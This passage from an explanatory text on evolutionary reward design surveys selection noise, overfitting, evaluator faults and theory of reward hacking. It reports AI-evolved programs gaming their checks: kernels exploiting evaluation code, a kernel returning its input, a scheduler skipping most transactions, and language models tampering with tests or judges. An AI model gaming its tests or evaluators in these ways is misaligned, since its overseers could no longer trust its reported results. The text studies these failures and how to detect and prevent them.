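The remedy is to train new agents on the best formulas with fresh random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random events. Doing this for the winner alone gives an honest estimate of its quality, 1.53 on average, but doesn't improve the choice. Doing it for several finalists improves the choice too:

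| Procedure | Training runs | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 formulas, one run each | 40 | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| 160 formulas, one run each | 160 | 3.78 | 1.89 |
| 40 formulas, four runs each | 160 | 2.42 | 1.93 |
| 40 formulas, one run each, then ten fresh runs for each of the top five | 90 | about 2.1 | about 1.95 |

The last row counts only the fresh runs in the final score. That score is still slightly too high, because the search used it to choose among five finalists. An unbiased score would require another set of runs that isn't used to choose a formula.

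Testing the same trained agent in new episodes can rule out a lucky test, but not a lucky training run. That is enough if the designers want to use that agent. If they want to train other agents on the formula, they have to repeat the training with new seeds.

With elitism, a formula that keeps its score from one lucky run can outrank better ones and keep being selected as a parent. Scoring it again in each generation prevents this but requires extra training runs.

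Luck can affect which program a search finds even when it doesn't affect the program's score. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods in which a language model evolves programs. On one task, planning cheap data transfers, the score has no random element, so the highest-scoring program from many searches really is the best one found for that task. The number of searches still affected which method looked best. EvoX came last of the three when each method ran one search, and first when each kept the best of forty. A comparison between methods is therefore fair only if each had the same number of attempts.

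### Fit to one learner

More runs with the same learner can't show whether a formula suits only that learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested for this in rewards that people write by hand. (The 92% figure for trial and error that the Eureka paper cites comes from their survey, which had 24 respondents.) They call a learning algorithm, its settings and its environment a learning context. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a set of contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ does worse there but better across a wider range $D$:

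$$\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(r_1)] > \mathbb{E}_{D_1}[F(r_2)] \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(r_1)] < \mathbb{E}_{D}[F(r_2)]$$

Here $F(r)$ is the score of an agent trained on $r$.

#### The computational experiments

Booth and colleagues used the Hungry-Thirsty world with episodes of 200 steps. A reward is again a table of four numbers, which they list in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. Their score counts the steps without hunger over all of training, so it favours fast learning.

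They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 tables, ten agents per table, for 2,000 episodes each. They then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how much each experience changes the agent's estimates. The table [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8. In 1,000 further trials of each, it averaged about 12,600 steps without hunger at 0.99 and 94,300 at 0.8.

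Booth and colleagues found that the best table differed between every pair of settings they compared. For a discount factor of 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and for 0.5 it was [−1, −1, 0, 1]. They also tested whether the best table for one setting beat the top three from another, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Training neural networks on thousands of tables would have taken too long, so the researchers used 107 rewards that experts had written in the second study. They trained networks on each reward with four algorithms for 5,000 episodes. The algorithms were Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A2C. PPO and A2C both learn from the current policy's recent experience.

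They then compared the rankings of the rewards using Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Learners compared | Rewards | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
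| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A $\tau$ of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another with the first learner, it has about a 53% chance of also beating it with the second.

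These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Each ranking is based on averages of ten noisy trials, so luck decides the order of rewards that are about equally good. This moves $\tau$ towards zero even when two learners favour the same rewards. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best under a given reward table, so part of its effect on $\tau$ comes from a change in the objective.

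One result from Booth and colleagues also shows the effect of selection by luck. Among the 107 rewards, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] had one of the largest gaps between algorithms, averaging 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. When they ran it 30 more times with each algorithm, the new intervals centred on about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap shrank by nearly half. It was still large and statistically significant, so this reward does suit DDQN much better than A2C.

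PPO and A2C were the only pair that shared a best reward, [0, 0, 1, 1], which rewards the agent only for not being hungry. Singh and colleagues had found many reward tables that beat this kind of fitness-based reward, but their agents used Q-learning. An evolved reward can lose its whole advantage when the learning algorithm changes. Gulčíková's CartPole results, which also depended on the algorithm, support this.

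#### The study of experts

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to train the best agent they could in the same world. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for finishing in the top ten. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one.

The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all (97%) used a shaped reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain one.

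To test for overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a person's final reward as overfit if an earlier one scored at least 20,000 higher with any of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 people (68%) had overfit. The 22 exclude eight people who had tried only one reward or submitted one that didn't work even in the easiest layout. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored 1,031.

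The 68% figure depends on a loose definition. A difference of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is four steps per episode, and each person's final reward could lose in any of several comparisons. The scores were again averages of ten trials, and the average for [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] had changed by more than 90,000 when the researchers repeated the trials. Some of the 15 people may therefore have been counted because of chance. But chance is a much less likely explanation for a gap like the one between 138,092 and 1,031.

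#### What this means for a search

An evolutionary search works like these experts, but it makes far more attempts and usually keeps the learner fixed throughout. A warehouse that will always train its carts in the same way can use a formula that suits only that way of training. Such a formula causes problems when someone changes the learner or reads the formula as a description of the task.

Retraining the finalists with a different algorithm shows how much of their advantage depends on the learner. A search can also average $F$ over several learners from the start, which multiplies the computation needed. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also suggest that methods that first search for a reward and then tune the rest of the learner might work better if they searched for both together.

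### Fit to the training environments

In the same study, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward without using a learning algorithm, and compared its score with that of the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to equally good behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible.

One reward that failed this harder test was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets 0.5 at every step. An agent that eats while it isn't thirsty gets 1 per step, but it soon becomes thirsty again and then gets −0.05 per step on the walk back to the water. Making the trip earns more reward than staying when the food is three steps away, but when it is nine steps away, the agent does better by staying at the water, where it never eats.

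The experts had good reason to avoid this, since their task was to write a reward that worked in any layout. But each new agent got a random layout, and only a third of the possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners. An expert who trained the minimum of three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

A search with too few environments has the same problem, and more freedom to fit its formulas to them. Suppose the food is in the north-east corner in every test. A formula that includes the agent's position can reward it for going north-east, and will probably beat a formula that works anywhere. Niekum avoided this by scoring each formula across a distribution of environments, so that a formula had to capture what they have in common. The average score can still be high when a formula fails completely in a rare layout, so it is worth recording the score in the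 worst environment too.

To test for this kind of fit, designers set some environments aside before the search begins. Afterwards, they train new agents in those environments, some on the winning formula and others on a different reward for comparison. Gulčíková's variants of CartPole were a test of this kind. DERL's new household tasks instead tested whether agents that had already trained on other tasks could apply what they had learned. An agent can fail that test even if its formula would be a good objective in the new environment.

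A formula can score lower in a held-out test because its search score was partly luck or because it was fitted to the search environments, so it helps to measure the two effects separately. Suppose a cart formula scores 18 in the search, 17 with fresh seeds in the same warehouses, and 12 in new warehouses. About one point of the drop was luck. The other five may reflect a poor fit to the new warehouses, or the new warehouses may be harder. If carts trained on $d - 0.1e$ also score five points less there, the new warehouses are probably harder.

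A held-out score also becomes as biased as the original if designers look at it, adjust the search and try again, because they are then selecting on it. To guard against this, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also ranks the ERA methods without the seven tasks that had been used at some point during development.

### Faults in the evaluator

All these tests assume that $F$ is worth maximising. A search can also find a weakness in the evaluator, which may lie in one of three places. The measurement is at fault if the code calculates something other than what its designers meant. The simulator is at fault if the code correctly measures events that couldn't happen in reality. The choice of fitness score is at fault if the measurement and the simulator both work but a high score still doesn't mean good behaviour.

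Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 cases from researchers who had seen evolution produce something unexpected. They chose these from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how such failures happen but not how often. Three of the cases illustrate the three kinds of fault:

- **Choice of fitness score.** Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some of the new creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air. They scored nearly ten times as high as before without jumping.
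- **Measurement.** GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. The scoring code gave full marks when it found no files, so that program and all the others in the population got perfect scores.
- **Simulator.** In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a better score for less mechanical stress. Almost at once, he had controllers with nearly perfect scores. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero.

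Krcah's second score removed the loophole in his first but introduced another. His measurements and simulator were working correctly, so he could find the problem only by watching the creatures.

#### The AI CUDA Engineer

Newer systems use a language model to write the candidates, and the same kinds of fault have reappeared. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code, but outsiders who tried to verify these speed-ups couldn't.

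The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had avoided the check for correct results. The company confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", along with other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The designers meant to score only correct kernels, but the evaluation code also gave high scores to kernels it had never properly checked.

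*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness of this kind in KernelBench, a standard set of kernel tasks. KernelBench ran the correct reference kernel before the new kernel, so the new kernel could read the finished answer from memory.

In a September 2025 follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI's researchers (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) ran a new evolutionary system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they left out the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels that passed the official check had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The drop in the average may not all be due to cheating, because some of the flawed tasks compared new kernels with needlessly slow code, which inflates the speed-up of even a legitimate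 kernel.

KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one configuration of inputs. Lange and colleagues built a replacement that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures running time in several ways. *JustGoal* (2026) reports that a check of KernelBench that year found a kernel still exploiting the single configuration. The kernel, written by GPT-5.5, had an apparent speed-up of 374 times. It was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but for the test's input shapes it just returned its input.

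#### A scheduler that skips the work

The clearest recent case comes from Oved and colleagues. One of their tasks was to schedule database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. The score is

$$F = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

where the makespan is the time until the last scheduled transaction finishes. Each test had three workloads of 100 transactions. The validity check made sure that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule, but not that every transaction appeared.

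| Method | Best score in 40 searches | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's winner scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99. Its score was about four times any earlier result. The fault was again in the measurement. The formula makes sense for complete schedules, but the code applied it to incomplete ones.

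Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 searches found this exploit. A study with one search would have had a 5% chance of finding it, and a study with three about 15%. More searching makes a winner more likely to depend on a fault in the score, as well as on luck. OpenEvolve's winner is more worrying in practice because its gain could easily pass for a real improvement. It left out about 45 transactions from a single workload and scored only 13% more than a complete schedule.

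Once an exploit appears, selection spreads it. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada point out in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. In their system, a separate language-model agent reads the code of each candidate that passes its tests and prevents those it judges to be cheating from becoming parents.

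People can also check the scoring code for weaknesses before the search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. An AI critic reviewed their scoring code and caught many common loopholes, but exploits were still frequent. In one case, the evolved code defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length".

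In all the cases since GenProg's, the search evolves a program that runs next to the scoring code. An arithmetic reward formula can't delete a file or redefine a list. It affects the score only through the agent it trains, so it can exploit a fault only if the agent's behaviour can. Krcah's and Feldt's cases apply directly to reward formulas, since both depended on behaviour in a simulated world. The scheduler's case also applies if an agent can finish early by leaving out part of the work. Reward functions that a language model writes as code are closer to the kernels, because they run inside the training program.

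### Why a second test with the same score can't help

Suppose designers could put a number on how well a policy $\pi$ serves the intended goal, $G(\pi)$. The fitness score would then be

$$F(\pi) = G(\pi) + B(\pi)$$

where $B$ is the error in the score, such as the credit a schedule gets for skipping transactions. Unlike luck, $B$ depends on the behaviour, so it comes back whenever the behaviour does.

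Suppose $G$ and $B$ each have variance 1 across 40 formulas, with no luck involved. As in the earlier calculation, the winner scores 3.06 on average, and only half of that is real. But this time the winner averages 3.06 again on fresh seeds. It also does so in new environments, if the agent behaves the same way there and the same code scores it. The designers would see a stable score, which looks like confirmation.

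This happened with the scheduler. Each evaluation used randomly drawn workloads, so Oved and colleagues evaluated the best program from every search again to make sure it hadn't just been given easy workloads. The exploit still worked, because a program that skips 99 transactions can skip them in any workload, and the check was still missing.

Held-out tests can reveal a fault in the old tests rather than in the score. The kernel that returned its input would fail on new input shapes, because the evaluator would compare its output with the right answer. Feldt's controllers would fail in a simulator without the overflow, but would still pass with a heavier aircraft in the original simulator. A new simulator wouldn't help with Krcah's toppling poles, because toppling is physically realistic and the score rewards it.

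A check can find an error in $F$ only if it uses something that $F$ leaves out, such as a count of the scheduled transactions or a reading of the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching coding agents that cheat on programming problems, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. A language model that judged the solutions was very good at detecting clear cases, and held-out test cases added very little.

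A judge of this kind can also contribute to the fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid whether the robot had done its task. More clips from that angle would not have shown it either. People noticed the problem when they looked at the clips, and the researchers rendered them again from a better angle.

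## Why can an agent score well on the formula and badly on the goal?

Training moves an agent towards whatever behaviour its formula rewards most. Early in training, the behaviour that scores well may also serve the intended goal. Once the agent has become good at collecting the reward, it may score well through behaviour that doesn't serve that goal. One cause is that the formula leaves out something the designers want.

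### An omitted quantity

Suppose a robot has ten hours a day for two jobs. It spends $a$ hours on the first and $b$ on the second, and the designers value the result at $U = \ln a + \ln b$, so each extra hour on a job is worth less than the one before. The formula counts only $a$. If the robot starts with one hour on the first job and nine on the second, training moves hours from the second to the first:

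| $a$ | $b$ | Formula | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

Until the hours are equal, a higher formula value means a better result. After that, every gain on the formula lowers $U$, which falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

This can mislead a search even when its fitness score is perfect. Suppose $F$ is $U$ itself, and the inner loop happens to stop training when the robot spends about five hours on each job. The formula then gets the highest possible score, but if the designers train their final robot for longer, it will neglect the second job. Gulčíková's final CartPole agents, for example, trained five times as long as the agents in her search.

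Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so at the limit one can rise only if another falls. The agent's formula rises with every attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. Whatever the formula, utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, provided that three conditions hold:

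- The agent keeps going until the formula is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, the possible states with at least a given utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever the level.)
- An omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The second condition fails if the designers value the two jobs at $a + b$, because moving an hour from one to the other then leaves the total at 10. The condition tends to hold when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if the extra utility per extra unit of resources used on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The third condition fails if some rule guarantees the second job at least an hour a day, since training could not then push $U$ below 2.20.

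One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. If the formula counts only two of these, the sum of all four ends up lower than it started, whichever two are chosen.

One remedy is to stop the agent from changing any attribute that the formula omits. Any gain on a suitable formula is then a gain in utility. But the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown, and designers who could write it down could often put its items in the formula instead.

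Another remedy is for a person to watch the agent and revise the formula at intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the agent never wastes resources, the person can do better by including the attributes that currently bring the most utility for the resources they use. When the robot spends one hour on the first job, that means counting $a$, and when it spends five hours on each job, it means stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each revision improves matters only within some distance of the current state, so the person has to react before the agent has changed too much. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

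An evolutionary search also revises its formula repeatedly, but it selects revisions using $F$. If $F$ also omits the second job, running more generations will not restore it.

### Unhackable rewards

A formula can fail even if it omits nothing. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a formula is safe no matter how an agent optimises it. They represent the goal as a second reward function, the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the formula ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable. An unhackable formula may still rate two policies as equal when the true reward ranks one higher.

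Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A formula that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A formula that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. It ranks the attic alone above the kitchen alone, which are equal under the true reward, but it never reverses one of the true reward's rankings.

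That safety disappears if the robot can also act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin each day and cleans the attic only on heads. It then averages 0.5 on both the formula and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 on the formula and 1 on the true reward, so the worse robot now scores higher on the formula.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all policies are allowed, including random ones, some change of policy will raise the score on the formula and lower the score on the goal, unless the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A constant formula avoids the conflict, but an agent can't learn from it.

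The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the expected number of visits to it, with later visits discounted. We can therefore plot a policy as a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, and draw a reward as an arrow in the same space. The return rises in the direction of the arrow and stays constant along lines perpendicular to it.

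If the arrows for two rewards point in different directions, their lines of equal return cross. Some changes in policy then raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. A policy that can change slightly in every direction can make such a change, and the two rewards rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. Only rewards whose arrows point the same way avoid this, and they rank all policies identically.

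With a finite list of policies, such a step may not end at a listed policy. In the warehouse, $F$ counts undamaged parcels, which is $d - c$. With only the hurried, brisk, careful and parked carts on the list, $d - 2c$ gives the same ranking as $F$. But a cart that learned to make 20 deliveries with 2.5 collisions would beat the careful cart on $d - c$, by 17.5 to 16, and lose on $d - 2c$, by 15 to 16.

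Skalse and colleagues also claimed that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies with at least two different visit counts, there is a formula that is unhackable, not constant, and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and one scores higher on the true reward, a formula can rank them the same way, rank them the opposite way, or score them equally, and none of these options meets all three conditions.

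The impossibility result still applies when designers consider only policies that do well on the formula, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both sets allow small changes in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very demanding. It counts a formula as hackable if some strange policy does badly on the formula and well on the goal, even if training would never find that policy. They remark that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nearly every evolved formula will be hackable in this sense, including very good ones. To know whether an agent will go wrong in practice, one has to look at the path training takes.

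### Why improvement turns into decline

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study that path in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

A robot has six hours to work on a house. It takes two hours to clean a room thoroughly and one hour to tidy it. The designers want as many clean rooms as possible, but the formula is $x + y$, where $x$ is the number of rooms cleaned and $y$ is the number only tidied. Suppose the robot can clean or tidy a fraction of a room. It starts by doing nothing and always changes its behaviour in the direction that increases the formula's value fastest.

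| Stage | Clean rooms, $x$ | Tidied rooms, $y$ | Formula | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All six hours in use | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| End of training | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

While the robot has time to spare, the fastest way to raise $x + y$ is to increase both equally, which also improves the goal. Once the six hours are full, the robot can raise the sum only by giving up a clean room for two tidied ones. The time limit causes this change in behavior; the formula stays the same.

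Training an agent on a formula can improve the true reward at first and then reduce it. Plotted as points, the visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training roughly follows the path through this solid along which the formula's score rises most steeply, and the path bends whenever it reaches a face. If the directions in which the formula's score and the true reward rise fastest are less than 90 degrees apart, both improve until the first bend. After a bend, the true reward may fall while the formula's score keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues also show that the formula's score rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path continues, which makes a decline in the true reward more likely later in training.

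This leads to a rule for stopping early. The designers choose an angle $\theta$ that they believe is at least as large as the angle between the two arrows. Training stops before the first stretch on which

$$\frac{\text{gain in the formula's return}}{\text{distance moved in visit counts}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the length of the formula's arrow, leaving out any part that can't affect how policies rank.

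In the cleaning example, the arrows are $(1, 1)$ for the formula and $(1, 0)$ for the goal. The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the right-hand side is $0.707 \times 1.414 = 1$. On the first stretch, the formula gains 1.41 per unit of distance, which is more than 1, so training continues. On the second, it gains 0.45, which is less than 1, so training stops at two clean rooms and two tidied ones.

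The rule is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could get worse. If the designers had wanted tidied rooms, continuing would have raised the total from 2 to 6. Even if they wanted clean rooms, a robot that stops there cleans fewer than the three it could have cleaned by never tidying. The result also depends heavily on the chosen angle. If the designers had wrongly believed that the angle was below 18 degrees, training would have continued to the end and left no clean rooms.

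Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a formula affects the true reward in small simulated worlds: grids, cliffs, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make formulas. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the formula increased. Because the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate of how often an evolved formula would fail this way. Their rule for stopping optimisation early prevented every decline, but using it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

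To use the rule on an evolved formula, designers need an upper bound on the angle between the formula and a goal that nobody has written down. They could estimate this bound by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. They also need the visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment. If training doesn't follow the steepest path, it may stop too soon, but if the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

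### What more capable agents do

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied several sources of pressure on a formula besides training time. They wrote nine faulty formulas for four simulated tasks with a known true reward. Some formulas had the right terms with the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right kind of thing in too small an area.

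| Task | True reward | Fault in the formula | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Weight: acceleration costs too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Weight: lane changes cost too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measure: average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Area: counts speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
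| Epidemic | Health, economy, political cost | Weight: health counts too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Measure: ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Points, smooth movement | Weight: smoothness counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Measure: rewards survival without shooting | No | No |
| Insulin doses | Low cost of treatment | Measure: counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

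Pan and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally scored higher on the formula and lower on the true reward.

The clearest case is a formula that rewards average speed on a motorway. The agent controls some of the cars, including one waiting to join from a slip road. With a small neural network, the agent learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. With a larger one, it learned to stop the car on the slip road and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway drove faster, but the passengers in the waiting car never got to work.

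In the epidemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the network scored well on the formula. But it also restricted people's lives when they could see few signs of infection, which is politically difficult and was not part of the formula.

Pan and colleagues describe the sudden changes as phase transitions. The true reward looks stable up to a certain network size, beyond which the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Testing a formula on a series of small agents and extending the trend would miss the drop. This is a particular danger for an evolutionary search, which has to train thousands of agents and so has good reason to keep them small.

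Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In traffic, giving the agent more precise control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the formula's value stayed about the same. In the epidemic, more accurate information about infections had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on the formula that undervalued smooth movement first raised and then lowered the true reward, though Pan and colleagues don't count that formula among the five failures.

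Greater capability can also help. In the version of Riverraid that rewards survival without shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it survive indefinitely.

These failures also occur when the formula is strongly correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found such a correlation across an agent's runs in most cases, even after the agent had learned to exploit the formula. A high correlation between an evolved formula and some trusted measure is therefore weak evidence that the formula is safe to maximise.

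They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small agent that people had checked. One detector gave a bad agent a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 89% of the time on one traffic task, but only 45% of the time on the epidemic task, slightly worse than guessing. Every detector they tried fell below 60% on at least one task.

### Language models

Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch. Language models have more ways to satisfy a formula, because they start out with a wide range of skills. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, review the evidence and sort the exploits into four levels:

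- **Surface features.** The model writes longer, more polite or more agreeable answers because these tend to score well.
- **Reasoning.** It reaches the right final answer by a guess or a memorised pattern and makes up the steps.
- **The evaluator.** It learns the weaknesses of the program or model that judges it.
- **The environment.** It changes the tests, logs or tools on which the score depends.

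Wang and colleagues explain all four by compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different answers get the same score. If a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same reward. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. They present this as a hypothesis that unifies existing results, and it is too general to predict which formula will fail. But it suggests looking for pairs of behaviours that a formula scores equally and asking which is easier.

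A formula made of measured quantities is most obviously vulnerable to the first level. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics experiment may be an example, since equal marks for formatting lowered accuracy. But the accuracy figures alone don't show whether the agents were pursuing those marks or whether the extra terms just made it harder to learn from the signal for correct answers.

Wang and colleagues also cite recent evidence that training a model to exploit one score, even through apparently harmless shortcuts, can make it more likely to deceive or to game oversight in other tasks. If so, a faulty formula could do damage beyond its own task when the agent is a language model, as in DERL.

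### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

In the traffic example, average speed is a reasonable formula as long as cars drive roughly as people do. It fails when a car parks on the slip road, which human drivers almost never do. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a definition and a remedy on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*.

One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, which is a familiar way of behaving, such as a model of human driving. A formula is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The formula is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

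*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this standard is much easier to satisfy than Skalse and colleagues' definition, and proves that its own repaired rewards satisfy it. But the standard compares the agent only with the base policy, so a formula passes even if the resulting agent is barely better than that policy and far from the best possible.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how well an agent must do on the goal:

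$$\Delta_G \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_R - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

$\Delta_R$ is how much the agent's average reward on the formula exceeds the base policy's, and $\Delta_G$ is the same difference for the true reward. Both are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's states and actions differ from the base policy's.

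The divergence $\chi^2$ grows quickly when an agent often does something that was rare under the base policy. Suppose a car is stopped 1% of the time under the base policy, and consider only whether it is stopped or moving. If the agent raises this to 2%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01, but if it raises it to 50%, $\chi^2$ is about 24.

If the correlation is 0.8, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6. An agent that gains 0.4 on the formula with a $\chi^2$ of 0.25 must then gain at least $(0.4 - 0.6 \times 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125$ on the goal. An agent that gains 1.0 with a $\chi^2$ of 4 has a weaker guarantee, despite its larger gain on the formula. Its lower bound is $(1 - 0.6 \times 2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so it may have made things worse on the goal.

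The remedy is to subtract a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the agent's return during training. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of actions and grows more slowly than $\chi^2$ when the agent does something the base policy rarely does.

Comparing an agent's actions with those of the base policy can miss the problem when small changes build up. In the insulin task, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The difference is much easier to see in the states than in the actions, which may be one reason Pan and colleagues' detectors were unreliable.

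Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks and on a chatbot. The chatbot's formula was a small neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, with a larger and more robust network as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
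|---|---|---|---|---|
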